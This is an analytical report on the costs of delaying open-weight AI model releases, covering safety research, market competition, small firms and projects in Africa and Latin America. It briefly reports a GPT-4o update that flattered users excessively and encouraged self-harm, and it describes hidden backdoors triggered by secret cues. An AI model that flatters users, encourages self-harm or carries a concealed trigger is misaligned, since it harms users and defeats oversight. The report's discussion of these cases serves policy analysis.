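Even if the effect is entirely real, an assessor cannot infer from it how much a six-month delay would set back safety research. Habibi counted all work on language models, including work that made them more capable, and a delay would postpone the extra work rather than cancel it. LLaMA was also an unusually large step for people without access to a company's models, while an open model released in late 2026 would join many others. The release Habibi studied also began closer to vetted access than to open publication. Meta at first gave the weights to researchers who applied, under a non-commercial licence, although somebody leaked them within about a week.

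The study does support the narrower claim that many researchers change what they are doing within weeks of a strong model becoming available, even if the resulting papers take much longer.

### Whether small models can stand in for large ones

Landay wants universities to build and study leading systems themselves rather than rely on "proxy models." If he is right that proxies are inadequate, an older or smaller open model is a poor substitute for one whose release is delayed. The evidence on whether proxies are adequate is mixed, and the answer depends a good deal on how small the proxy is.

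Some findings carry over well from one model to another. In Armstrong's experiments, size and developer made little difference once the map included suitable prompts. For example, a refusal tool built on a Llama model with one billion weights worked as well on a Llama model with 70 billion as a tool built on the larger model itself. Thinking Machines credits open weights with the broader discovery that built-in refusals are shallow. That discovery has also held up on much larger systems, including Zhipu's newest model.

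Other findings change with size. In the Pythia experiments, steering worked for five of 23 concepts in the smallest model (160 million weights) and nine of 23 in the largest (6.9 billion), where the average effect was more than three times as strong. Someone who had only the smallest model would have badly underestimated the method. However, most of the improvement came at the smaller sizes, and the number of steerable concepts did not increase between 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* cites earlier evidence that the success of steering often depends more on the data used to build the vector than on the model. An older open model may therefore be good enough for studying that data.

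Chlenski and colleagues at Meta tested stand-ins more directly. They gave eleven models the same yes-or-no questions about short passages. They measured agreement on answers by comparing how strongly the models leaned towards yes or no, and agreement on the evidence used by comparing how much that leaning changed when they deleted each sentence of the prompt. On a scale where 1 means that one model's scores are an exact linear function of the other's, the median pair scored 0.72 for answers and 0.45 for evidence. Agreement on evidence fell to 0.17 when they deleted single words instead of sentences.

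The gap between answers and evidence is partly an artefact, because two models that both get most questions right will agree on the answers for that reason alone. The gap mostly disappeared when the researchers separated questions whose correct answer was yes from those whose correct answer was no. But the 0.45 figure, which matters more for using one model to explain another, barely changed.

Closely related models agree much more. Two successive 70-billion-weight versions of Llama, 3.1 and 3.3, scored 0.96 for answers and 0.83 for evidence. The smallest model, a Qwen with half a billion weights, agreed poorly with all the others, including larger Qwens. If a delayed model is an update of one that is already open, researchers may lose little by working on the earlier version. If it is the developer's first open model, or a new design, they have no closely related model to use instead.

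An open model used as a stand-in for a closed one may also work for some questions and fail on others. Chlenski's team used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to predict which sentence in a passage had most influenced GPT-4o. When one sentence strongly supported Qwen's own answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance. On the other two-thirds of the questions, it was right 47% of the time.

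This evidence doesn't establish what happens in the largest models. The biggest model whose internals Armstrong's group examined has 72 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has nearly 40 times as many.

The best reason to want frontier weights is that some behaviour may exist only in frontier models. If older open models don't reason about their own training, for example, researchers can't use them to find out what happens inside GLM-5.3 when it does. A developer that sees similar behaviour in its next model and delays releasing the weights would also delay research into that behaviour, unless it gives some outsiders early access.

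### Who can run a 2.8-trillion-weight model

Many researchers could not use K3's weights even if they had them. The 1.56-terabyte download works out to about 4.5 bits per weight, so Moonshot has already compressed it heavily. Armstrong's group compressed its two largest models to four bits per weight to run them, but doing the same to K3 would shrink it only slightly.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that running a model takes about 20% more memory than its weights. For K3 this comes to roughly 1.9 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes and cost about $32,000 in early 2025, so K3 would need at least 14 of them. Servers usually hold eight chips, which raises the number to 16 and the cost to about $510,000, not counting the servers, electricity or staff. At the same price per chip, DeepSeek's V3 needed eight chips, or about $256,000.

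Changing a model's weights takes far more memory than running the model. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that full fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes, or eight bytes per weight. At that rate, K3 would need about 22 terabytes, which would require 160 H200s costing roughly $5 million. Methods that train only a small set of added weights are much cheaper, and they are enough for many safety studies.

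Renting chips can make a short project affordable. Assuming a chip rents for $3 an hour, 16 of them cost about $8,000 for a week of continuous use. A well-funded university group could pay that for a few experiments, but a student probably could not. Training a sparse autoencoder may also take much longer than a week.

Computing power is a constraint even inside large companies. Chlenski and colleagues had limited computing power, so they used hosted versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama models and could not examine those models' internals, even though their own employer had published the weights. Public weights are of little help to researchers in that position, because the firms that host open models mostly sell access to the models' outputs, not their activations.

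Software is another obstacle. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) exaggerates when it calls work on activations effectively impossible for large models with existing tools, which it says fail above ten billion weights. Armstrong's group did such work on models of 70 and 72 billion weights. The paper also presents a way to record and steer activations in a model split across several chips, without gathering the weights or activations in one place. This method works on models of up to 70 billion weights.

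Poorer research groups can still benefit indirectly from the release of a very large model. After DeepSeek published R1, for example, people could use small models trained to imitate it, some of which run on a personal computer. Delaying a large model's release may also delay these smaller ones. However, they are different models, so a finding about a small model needs to be checked on the original.

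So developers are most likely to delay models that are harder for researchers to use. Delaying a 30-billion-weight model would interrupt many more projects than delaying K3, but a developer usually has less reason to worry about the smaller model.

### Counting projects and months

An assessor can start with papers that used the developer's last open model in the year after its release, and sort them by the access they needed. Interviews with researchers can identify planned projects. The assessor can then exclude projects that could use an API, hosted fine-tuning or an older open model, and those whose teams lack the hardware to run the new model.

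The numbers below are invented to show the method. They assume 100 planned safety projects on a model the size of K3.

| Kind of project | Planned | Need the weights | Also have the hardware | No older model will do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 15 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Internals | 20 | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| Exact replication | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 12 | 7 |

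A six-month delay would then delay seven projects by six months each, for a loss of 42 project-months. Counting all 100 projects would give 600. If the model were small enough for all 30 teams to run, and older models could still substitute for it in the same proportion of each kind of project, the loss would be 105 project-months.

A rival release can reduce the loss for some projects. Suppose another developer publishes an equally good model after two months. The five fine-tuning and internals projects might switch to it and lose two months each. The two replications need the original model, so they would still lose six months each. The total would then fall to 22 project-months.

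The last column of the table is the hardest to fill in, and Chlenski's two measures can help. Both require only an API that returns probabilities, so an assessor can compare the new hosted model with an older open one before anyone outside the developer has the weights. High agreement on evidence, like that between the two Llama versions, would suggest the older model is good enough for studies of what drives an answer. It would be weaker evidence that the older model is good enough for studies of internal mechanisms. Chlenski's team found that models can be very similar in which words they attend to and still differ in which parts of the prompt affect their answers.

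Counting project-months also gives a minor study the same weight as a major one. An assessor who knows which projects matter most should give those more weight, but researchers will tend to rate their own projects highly.

### Findings that arrive too late

Some findings, such as a working new method for training sparse autoencoders, will be about as useful if they arrive six months late, though any research that builds on them will also start later. A finding about a flaw in one model loses value faster, because people stop using the model.

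Suppose a developer keeps a model on its service for 12 months, and a white-box study takes four months from the day the weights are published. If the developer publishes the weights at launch, the study comes out in month four and is useful to the model's customers for eight months. With a six-month delay, it comes out in month ten and is useful for two months, so customers lose three-quarters of the benefit. With a nine-month delay, it comes out in month 13, after the developer has retired the model.

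Open-weight models often stay in use longer than this because people keep their copies. A late warning can still help a company that has built a downloaded model into its systems, but the company has to act on it itself. Casper and colleagues contrast this with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a hosted model. After its release, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version.

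The evaluators could find that problem by using the hosted model. Outsiders can look for similar faults during a waiting period, while the developer can still fix them or decide not to publish. They are much less likely to find a backdoor, a behaviour trained into the model to appear only on a secret cue, if the only sign of it is in the activations. Outside researchers need the weights to examine activations, and an ordinary delay gives them the weights too late for a warning to stop the release.

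## Estimating the loss to competition and smaller firms

A business can usually start using a new model the day the developer puts it online, and most businesses don't need to inspect its internals. Until the weights are released, however, a business can't buy access to the model from another provider or run it on its own servers. Each business's loss depends mainly on the quality and price of the next-best model it could use.

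The open letter Microsoft published in July 2026 credits open weights with lowering costs through competition. Competition does this in several ways, and a delay affects some of them much more than others.

### How a free model limits what closed providers can charge

If a closed provider charges $2 for work that an open model does about as well for 20 cents, its customers can threaten to leave. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that this threat holds prices down even when nobody leaves, because the provider knows they could. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, which performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price. The paper bases this argument on bargaining theory and does not measure how much closed providers' prices fell.

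Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found a pattern in prices from 2020 to 2026 that fits this argument at the cheaper end of the market. Prices halved about every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. In May 2024 DeepSeek offered its open-weight V2 at $0.14 per million input tokens, and that July OpenAI launched the closed GPT-4o-mini at $0.15. Du dates the sharpest change in the price trend to the start of May 2024. But OpenAI also launched GPT-4o that month, at a sixth of GPT-4's original price, and the test uses only 60 prices, so it cannot show how much of the change open weights caused.

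Prices for the most expensive models show no such steady decline. DeepSeek priced its reasoning model R1 at $0.55 in early 2025, when OpenAI was charging $15 for its reasoning model, o1. A quarter later, Du's figure for reasoning models was still $10. Customers who want the best model seem willing to pay for it even when a much cheaper one is nearly as good.

During a delay, open models that are already public still hold down prices for the work they can do, but customers lose whatever downward pressure the new model would have put on the prices of better models.

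### Competition between hosts

Once the weights are public, any firm with the hardware can sell access to the model. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found 16 providers of DeepSeek-V3 on the marketplace OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had five listings, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set the price.

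That summer, customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. Nagle and Yue attribute the gap mainly to competition between hosts. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was weak (-0.23), and some open models probably also cost less to run.

During a waiting period, the delayed model has only one seller, so hosts cannot compete to offer it until its weights are released. How much customers lose depends on how quickly hosts would have cut the price. Most of K3's hosts did not cut it at first, perhaps because the model's licence requires the larger ones to negotiate with Moonshot.

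Small firms depend on hosts because open weights are not free to run, as Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* puts the cost of a server for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at roughly $15,000 a month. At the average closed-model price of $1.86 per million tokens, a firm would have to use about eight billion tokens a month to break even on the server.

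The market has become less concentrated as open models have spread. Du finds that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. The index is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so it is 10,000 for a monopoly. OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34% while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13%. Even if DeepSeek's entire gain came from OpenAI, more than half of OpenAI's loss went to other companies, including closed rivals.

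### Small firms that build on open models, and small firms that release them

Training a leading model is too expensive for most companies. Du lists training costs of $340 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $5.4 million for DeepSeek-V3. A firm that starts from published weights pays only for the changes it makes. Cursor's maker did this, and in ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), Sacks says Thinking Machines also built on a Kimi model.

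During a delay, such firms can keep building on an older model, but they may have to redo some of the work when the new one arrives. A company that sells a coding tool in competition with the leading labs could lose customers in the meantime, though the delay probably wouldn't noticeably affect a company that sorts invoices.

Some costs of waiting are the same for every developer that wants to release weights, so they take up a larger share of a small developer's revenue. If a waiting period requires $1 million of monitoring and outside review, that is 5% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 million and 0.01% for one that takes in $10 billion. Lost sales, by contrast, tend to grow with the size of the company.

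A small developer may also lack the computing power to serve everyone during the wait. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand exceeded its capacity. Eleven days after launch, other hosts could serve the people it had turned away. Under a six-month wait, Moonshot would have lost their business to better-equipped rivals.

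### What OpenRouter's customers saved, and what they could have saved

Nagle and Yue also tried to estimate what open models are worth to the customers who use them. They recorded the price and daily usage of each model on OpenRouter from May to September 2025, when the marketplace handled just under 1% of the global market. They then matched the models to scores from two testing services, Artificial Analysis and LMArena.

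On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, the open models people used averaged 89.6% of the closed models' score. They averaged 83% on a coding test and 97% on LMArena, where people choose between two anonymous answers. Open models cost about a sixth as much, yet they accounted for only about 20% of the tokens and 4% of the revenue.

Open models were also catching up faster. For each week, Nagle and Yue took the best closed model and counted the weeks until an open model scored at least as well. On GPQA, the average was 27 weeks in the first half of 2024, 17 in the second half, and 13 in the first half of 2025. A three-month waiting period for every open developer would add 13 weeks, so customers would wait about as long for an equivalent open model as they did in early 2024.

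To estimate possible savings, the researchers looked for closed models that cost more and scored lower than some open model. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests at about a tenth of the price, but people used GPT-4.1 far more. The researchers then simulated moving all usage of such closed models to better open ones. In the median case, this cut total spending by 70.6%, which would save $24.8 billion a year in a market estimated at $35.1 billion in 2025.

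Customers did not save this money, because they did not switch. To estimate what open models were already saving people, Nagle and Yue calculated what users of open models would have paid for the cheapest closed model at least as good. The result was between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year. This is much less than the potential savings because few customers used open models, and because companies like Google also sold cheap closed ones.

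An estimate of a delay's cost should start from the smaller figure, because the $24.8 billion includes savings that customers were already not taking. For a three-month delay, a quarter of the smaller figure is about $90 million to $310 million. Even that range is based on every open model disappearing for three months, whereas a delay leaves the older ones available.

The smaller figure also excludes models that people run on their own machines or have fine-tuned, and it is based on the assumption that closed providers would not raise prices without open competition. A rise of just 1% in closed prices would have cost customers about $340 million a year, as much as the low estimate of what open models saved them directly.

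The main weakness of the larger figure is that nobody knows why customers stayed with closed models. After adjusting for price and test scores, Nagle and Yue found that open models were used 63% to 88% less than comparable closed ones. Benchmarks may miss qualities that matter in practice, such as reliability, and some customers wrongly believe that using an open model exposes their data. In Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle adds that firms have built systems around closed models and that the estimated savings do not subtract the cost of switching. If customers had good reasons to stay, much of the $24.8 billion could not have been saved.

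*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. The study compared different models, so it does not show how customers respond when one model gets cheaper.

Many customers have switched since then, as the growth of Chinese open models on OpenRouter shows. The savings from open models, and the loss from delaying them, are therefore probably larger now than in 2025. But OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, so customers elsewhere may have switched much less.

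### One firm's loss from a three-month delay

The prices in this example come from *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), which tested how well models write rules for detecting cyberattacks. With enough turns to finish the tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.74 and cost $2 for a run of 50 tasks. The closed Grok-4.6 scored 0.71 at $28, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 at $50.

A hypothetical small security company writes 20,000 such rules a month and wants to use GLM-5.3-flash, but the developer holds back the weights for three months. The table shows what the company would pay for the 60,000 rules it writes in that time. The number of rules is invented, as are the assumptions that the older model costs the same to run and that 2% more of its rules need a $10 correction.

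| What the company uses during the wait | Cost over three months | Loss from the delay |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-flash from its developer, at the same price | $2,400 | $0 |
| An older open model | $14,400 | $12,000 |
| Grok-4.6 | $33,600 | $31,200 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $60,000 | $57,600 |

The cheapest option the company can accept determines its loss. If its clients allow it to send their data to the developer, it loses nothing. If they don't, it loses $12,000 with the older model, or $31,200 if that model isn't good enough and the clients accept Grok's developer. Anyone who claims a loss of $57,600 has to explain why the company can't use any of the other three options.

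The loss also depends on how soon the company would have adopted the model. Suppose it needs six weeks to test any new model before relying on it. It can test the hosted version with made-up data, then switch when the weights come out in week 13. Without the delay it would have switched in week six, so it loses only seven weeks of savings, or about $16,800 at Grok's price.

Delaying some open models would not raise users' costs. K3 costs less per token than the leading closed models but uses many tokens to finish a job. Wing's *Kimi* puts K3's cost at $0.94 per benchmark task, compared with $0.55 for GPT-5.6 Terra and $0.31 for Grok 4.5. A firm that found Grok good enough would have had no financial reason to wait for K3's weights. Open models can also be much cheaper than closed ones. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a developer who estimated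 that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and under 50 cents on DeepSeek. But DeepSeek's existing models would remain available if it delayed the next one.

Adding up such losses across firms gives the loss to customers, which is larger than the loss to the economy as a whole. If the security company pays an extra $31,200 for Grok, part of the money covers additional computing and the rest is profit for Grok's developer. That profit is a transfer to the developer, so it is not a loss to the economy. But if the higher price makes the security company drop a product, its clients' loss is not offset by a gain to anyone else.

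### What economic models of openness predict

In Habibi's model, a developer chooses between opening its AI model permanently and keeping it proprietary for one more period to sell access. Keeping it closed is more attractive the further it is ahead of the best open model. His data on past releases show the same pattern, with a 10-point lead on a 100-point benchmark associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance that the developer opened the model. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion, on the grounds that a developer with a strong model can earn a lot by selling access to it.

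The models most likely to face a safety delay are also the ones developers are most likely to hold back anyway, so part of the delay may cause customers no additional loss.

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of what it costs the developer. In their model, developers open their weights because they learn from what other firms do with them and use this to improve the next model. A delay postpones that learning. A developer that only just finds openness worthwhile might then stop publishing weights, which would hurt customers far more than waiting a few months. The estimates are preliminary, and revenue from hosting the model during the delay would make the developer less likely to stop.

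Openness can also reduce investment by helping rivals. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider a developer that sells model access to a business, which adapts the model for its own customers, and a rival developer that arrives later. The more experience the business has with the original model, the less it wants to switch, so the original developer may charge a low fee at first to encourage use. Openness makes the original model easier to adapt, but the published tools and information also help the business switch to the rival's model.

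If the government then requires full openness, the original developer may expect to lose the business as a customer whatever it does. It raises its fee to earn what it can, and the business spends less on adapting the model. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the early harm exceeds the later benefit of easier switching. The trap can disappear if the business can apply its experience with the original model to the rival's model.

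This result is about compulsory openness, so it only weakly supports a compulsory delay. The investment that falls is the business's spending on adaptation. The analysis treats the quality of the original AI model as fixed, so it can't show whether openness discourages developers from training better models.

### Whether open release discourages investment in new models

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now leads OpenAI's strategic futures team, wrote on 17 July 2026, the day after K3's launch, that "open-weight models deter further AI capex" (capital spending). According to *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026), Ball accepts that open models spread AI about as quickly as closed ones. But he argues that if a free model soon matches every expensive one, investors can't earn back the cost of the next training run. He suggests that eventually only governments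 might pay for frontier models.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and has helped build them, largely agrees about the mechanism. In his July essay on K3, he writes that open models reduce the leading labs' profits and make it harder for them to raise money. He thinks this is good for society because it slows the development of the most advanced systems and spreads power more widely. But he doubts the effect is strong enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

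*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) disputes the economic case for delay. Linux does for free much of what Windows does, and companies have built Android and much of the cloud industry on it. Stout argues that if customers keep paying for the best models, free ones are little threat, and if they stop, the best models weren't worth the extra money. But Stout overlooks customers who value a better model but would rather wait four months to get it for free. If enough of them wait, a developer may be unable to fund a model that its customers would together have been willing to pay for.

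Investment has kept growing so far. Nagle and Yue cite an estimate of $520 billion for spending on AI infrastructure in 2025, and Wing puts capital spending in 2026 at about $725 billion. The two figures may cover different companies, and spending might have been higher without open models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* finds that competition currently affects mainly the models themselves, which American firms sell as part of a larger bundle of services. If Ball is right, labs that depend on selling access to models would therefore suffer first.

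A waiting period for all open models would give closed developers more time to profit from a lead. If open models trail by five months and the rule adds three, the lead lasts 60% longer. Ball's view implies that the extra investment this encourages is a benefit of the delay, while Lambert's implies that faster progress at the frontier is another drawback.

### The charge that safety rules protect incumbents

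Closed developers would profit from a longer lead, so their support for restrictions on open models invites suspicion. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that companies shape rules to serve their own interests. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for state regulation that he said was damaging startups. Amodei rejected the accusation (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

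In *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026) made a similar charge about Anthropic's campaign against distillation, since the company would gain if the government banned the Chinese developers it accuses. He expected that within about six months the government would ban or indefinitely delay open models well above the level of GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2. K3 and GLM-5.3 have both come out since.

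The usual reply is that a rule can be limited to models above a certain capability level, which exempts most small developers. Amodei has spoken favourably of such exemptions, and some small developers want them. According to Lambert, Reflection AI, an American startup that plans to release open models, asked for such exemptions at a meeting about the government's testing framework.

Such a threshold would exempt most university groups and startups. But a startup that built a frontier model would have to wait, and startups of that kind are the small companies that most threaten the incumbents. Moonshot, for example, has come close to the American leaders with far less money. An exemption for companies with low revenue would let Moonshot release its model without delay, but it would apply however dangerous the model was.

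A capability threshold also covers more developers over time unless someone raises it. Lambert expects regulators to raise it more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because closed companies lobby more effectively. Open models are only months behind the frontier, so a threshold set at the capability of today's best closed model could apply to several open developers within a year.

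An exemption for small developers also does not help small firms that use large developers' models. If Alibaba has to delay a Qwen release, a five-person company that builds on Qwen has to wait for it too.

The charge is more convincing against a waiting period than against the mandatory testing that Amodei proposes. Testing every capable model would cost Anthropic money too, but a waiting period for publishing weights adds no expense for a company that never publishes them. The waiting period may still reduce a real risk while protecting incumbents, so an assessor has to estimate both effects, whatever its supporters' motives.

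### Exclusive sales before release

A waiting period can also help a developer pay for an open model, because the developer is the only seller until the weights come out. daily.dev's *Open weights are quietly closing up* summarises Martin Alderson's argument that open models keep prices down the way generic drugs do. Generic drugs usually arrive after a patent has let the original company charge more and recover its research costs. A period of exclusive hosting could let an AI developer recover its costs in the same way.

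Suppose a model cost $30 million to develop. The developer earns $4 million a month after computing costs while it is the only host, and $1 million a month once other firms can sell the model. Delaying the open release by three months then earns the developer an extra $9 million, or 30% of the development cost. These numbers are invented, and a real developer might earn much less if it lacks computing power or if a rival publishes a similar model.

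Customers benefit from a delayed release if the developer would otherwise have kept the model closed or never built it. If the developer would have published the weights immediately, customers pay more for three months and get nothing in return. Immediate publication is not always the realistic alternative. According to the daily.dev summary, Meta has stopped releasing the weights of its newest models, and Alibaba increasingly keeps its models behind an API.

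A developer can also earn money from an open model after others start hosting it, as Moonshot can with K3. In the Scientific American article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that publishing a model lets a company with few chips reach more users through other firms' computers. Such a developer may gain little extra revenue from a long exclusive period and lose many potential users.

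### Separating commercial delays from safety delays

A safety rule causes only the months of delay beyond what the developer would have chosen anyway. Customers also lose out when a developer delays for commercial reasons, but removing the rule would not prevent that loss.

Outsiders often can't easily tell why a developer is waiting to release an open model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) notes that OpenAI approved the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss partly because the model was behind the frontier. Two days after that release, the company launched its more capable closed model, GPT-5. An open model weaker than GPT-5 is less dangerous and also less likely to take customers from it.

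The timing of a release may not show whether a developer delayed it to protect revenue or for safety. When a rival publishes an equally capable model, the developer's exclusive product loses much of its value, and the marginal risk of publishing its own weights also falls. A company with either motive might then publish the next day.

The commitments the developer made before the delay began are better evidence. If it named the findings that would end the delay, outsiders can check whether it released the model once it had them. Otherwise, its past releases give a rough idea of how long it would have waited for commercial reasons.

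A developer that earns money as the model's only host during a safety delay also has a reason to extend the delay. A rule against hosted sales during that period would remove the incentive, but the developer would then earn nothing from the model until release. A large company could probably absorb the lost income, but a startup with a year's cash would use up a quarter of it in a three-month delay.

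## Estimating the loss to poorer countries

While a developer holds back a model's weights, a clinic in Kenya can still use the hosted version, as a firm in California can. The delay hurts the clinic only if the hosted version suits it badly, for example because the model is weak in Swahili or because a foreign government could have the service switched off. A few projects in Africa and Latin America give some idea of how much people there depend on new weights.

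### Where hosted services fall short

The loss is clearest in language. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, while ChatGPT officially supported 59 worldwide in 2025, according to *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma et al., 2025). Companies that build models for everyone start with the languages that have the most speakers and data. Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further on a language the developer has neglected.

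A hospital or ministry can also keep its data inside the country by running an open model on its own servers. Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit, designed UlizaLlama, an open Swahili model, with this in mind. But open weights don't guarantee local storage, and Jacaranda runs its own text-message service for mothers on Amazon's cloud.

Hosted services usually charge in dollars for each request, so the bill rises when more people use the service or when the local currency falls. An organisation with its own server pays mostly up front, though it still has to import the chips.

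The last worry is that access to a model could be withdrawn. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that draws on a June 2026 workshop, describes how other countries reacted when the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable. They worried mainly about the American "kill switch", and less about the dangers that had prompted the block. The episode strengthened the case for what governments call AI sovereignty. In practice this tends to mean having an alternative, and rarely means building everything at home, which most experts think is unfeasible. Downloaded weights provide an alternative, though a less dependable one if they run on an American company's cloud.

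### How old the base models were

Most local projects take an existing open model, known as the base model, and train it further. The age of the base model when a team picks it gives a rough idea of how long its release could have been delayed without holding up the project. If the model has been public for a year, then with a three-month delay the weights would still have been available nine months before the team needed them.

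| Project | Base model | Age of the base | Measured at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflower, Uganda | Alibaba's Qwen 3 | 5 months | Project's paper, October 2025 |
| PROMPTS, Kenya | Meta's Llama 3 | 8 to 20 months | Case study, 2025 |
| Latam-GPT, Chile | Meta's Llama 3.1 | 18 months | Launch, February 2026 |
| MamaBot-Llama and Vax-Llama, Nigeria | Meta's Llama 3.1 | 26 months | Evaluation, September 2026 |

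These ages are upper limits, because they include the time each team spent on its own work. A delay does no harm if it ends before the team would have started using the model, but it could push back the whole schedule of a team that started on the day the weights came out.

Sunflower is the project a delay would most plausibly have hurt. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, wanted a model that could handle nearly all of the country's 40 or so languages, many of which have little text online. Its staff scanned out-of-print books, collected dictionaries and transcribed more than 500 hours of talk radio. They then trained two versions of Qwen 3, with 14 and 32 billion weights, on about 750 million characters of text. This stage took six hours on four H200 chips for the smaller model and eight hours on eight chips for the larger. At $3 per chip-hour, it would have cost about $260 for both models.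 That excludes later training stages, failed runs, data and salaries, which probably cost far more.

Akera and his co-authors tested translation in 31 Ugandan languages, and the larger Sunflower model was the most accurate in 24 of them. It averaged 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with a professional translation, compared with 0.19 for the unmodified Qwen 3. It also beat the best closed model in the test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 0.435 to 0.408 when translating into English and by 0.357 to 0.301 when translating from English. Sunflower did worse on general knowledge. It scored 42% on exam-style questions in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili, while OpenAI's closed GPT-4o scored 65%, so a Ugandan with a factual question might have been better off with GPT-4o.

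If Alibaba had published Qwen 3 three months later, Sunbird could have spent the time collecting data, since scanning books doesn't require a model's weights. It could also have used the previous generation. Before any training on Ugandan languages, a 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model translated them as well as the 32-billion-weight Qwen 3, though both did very badly. This is only weak evidence that the older model would have been good enough, since a newer or larger one may learn more from the same text. Because the main training run takes less than a day, Sunbird could have tried both.

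Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, was less exposed to delay. It launched Latam-GPT on a base model that several newer open models had already overtaken, so a few months' delay to the newest of those would have made no difference. Latam-GPT has 70 billion weights and works mainly in Spanish and Portuguese, with indigenous languages to follow, according to IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*. SpaceDaily reports that it cost $550,000 to develop and was trained on more than eight terabytes of data. Tech Policy Press questions whether the project can compete, since a large company can adapt its own model to Spanish and Portuguese at little extra cost. That objection seems fair for two of the world's biggest languages, but it is much weaker for Acholi, a Ugandan language in which ChatGPT misunderstood a question about how to apply for a passport.

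### A health service with three million users

PROMPTS, Jacaranda's text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers, has by far the best-documented audience of these projects. It works on basic phones. According to IDRC, a Canadian development agency that helped fund it, three million mothers had registered by February 2025, and the service received about 12,000 questions a day. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, describes how Jacaranda trained Llama 3 in Swahili and then on more than a million health questions and answers. The model answered 70% of incoming questions, and nurses handled the urgent ones. The whole service costs about $2.50 per mother, most of it paid by philanthropists, according to the Mulago Foundation's *Jacaranda Health*.

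AWS also credits PROMPTS with a 20% rise in prenatal visits. The figure comes from a company advertising its own product, and it covers the whole service, including reminders and calls from nurses, so it does not measure the effect of an open model.

Jacaranda has since moved PROMPTS to Google's Gemma models, and the service now takes more than 15,000 questions a day across four countries, according to MIT Solve's *PROMPTS*. So even a service this large can switch base models, which makes it less vulnerable to a delay by any one developer.

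An assessor could use such figures to roughly estimate the loss. If a better base model let PROMPTS answer 75% of questions automatically (an invented figure) instead of 70%, staff would have 750 fewer to deal with each day, out of 15,000. If Jacaranda would have started adapting the new model at once, a three-month delay would leave staff with about 67,500 extra questions, or four and a half days of the service's traffic. If Jacaranda would have waited six months to start adapting it anyway, the delay would cause no loss.

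### What else holds these projects back

A newer base model does little to help a project with poor data. HelpMum, a Nigerian organisation, used the same version of Llama 3.1 and the same training method for two health models, one on maternal care and one on vaccination. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026), two Nigerian doctors, both co-authors, rated answers to 100 questions on each subject without knowing which model had written them. They rated the maternal model about 5% above the unmodified Llama and the vaccination model about 5% below it. Compared with the unmodified Llama, critical problems halved in the maternal model's answers and nearly tripled in the vaccination model's.

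Doctor-prepared material made up about a third of the maternal data. GPT-4o had generated 89% of the vaccination data from web pages, and that dataset was only a quarter the size of the maternal one. Ajibade and colleagues blame the data's quality, though its smaller quantity may have contributed. Either way, better vaccination data would probably have helped HelpMum more than a base model three months newer.

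Stanford FSI finds that many national AI projects also lack clear funding and technical expertise, and that governments often haven't worked out which tasks need a frontier model and which need only a good-enough one. A ministry that doesn't yet know what it would use a model for loses little if its release is delayed.

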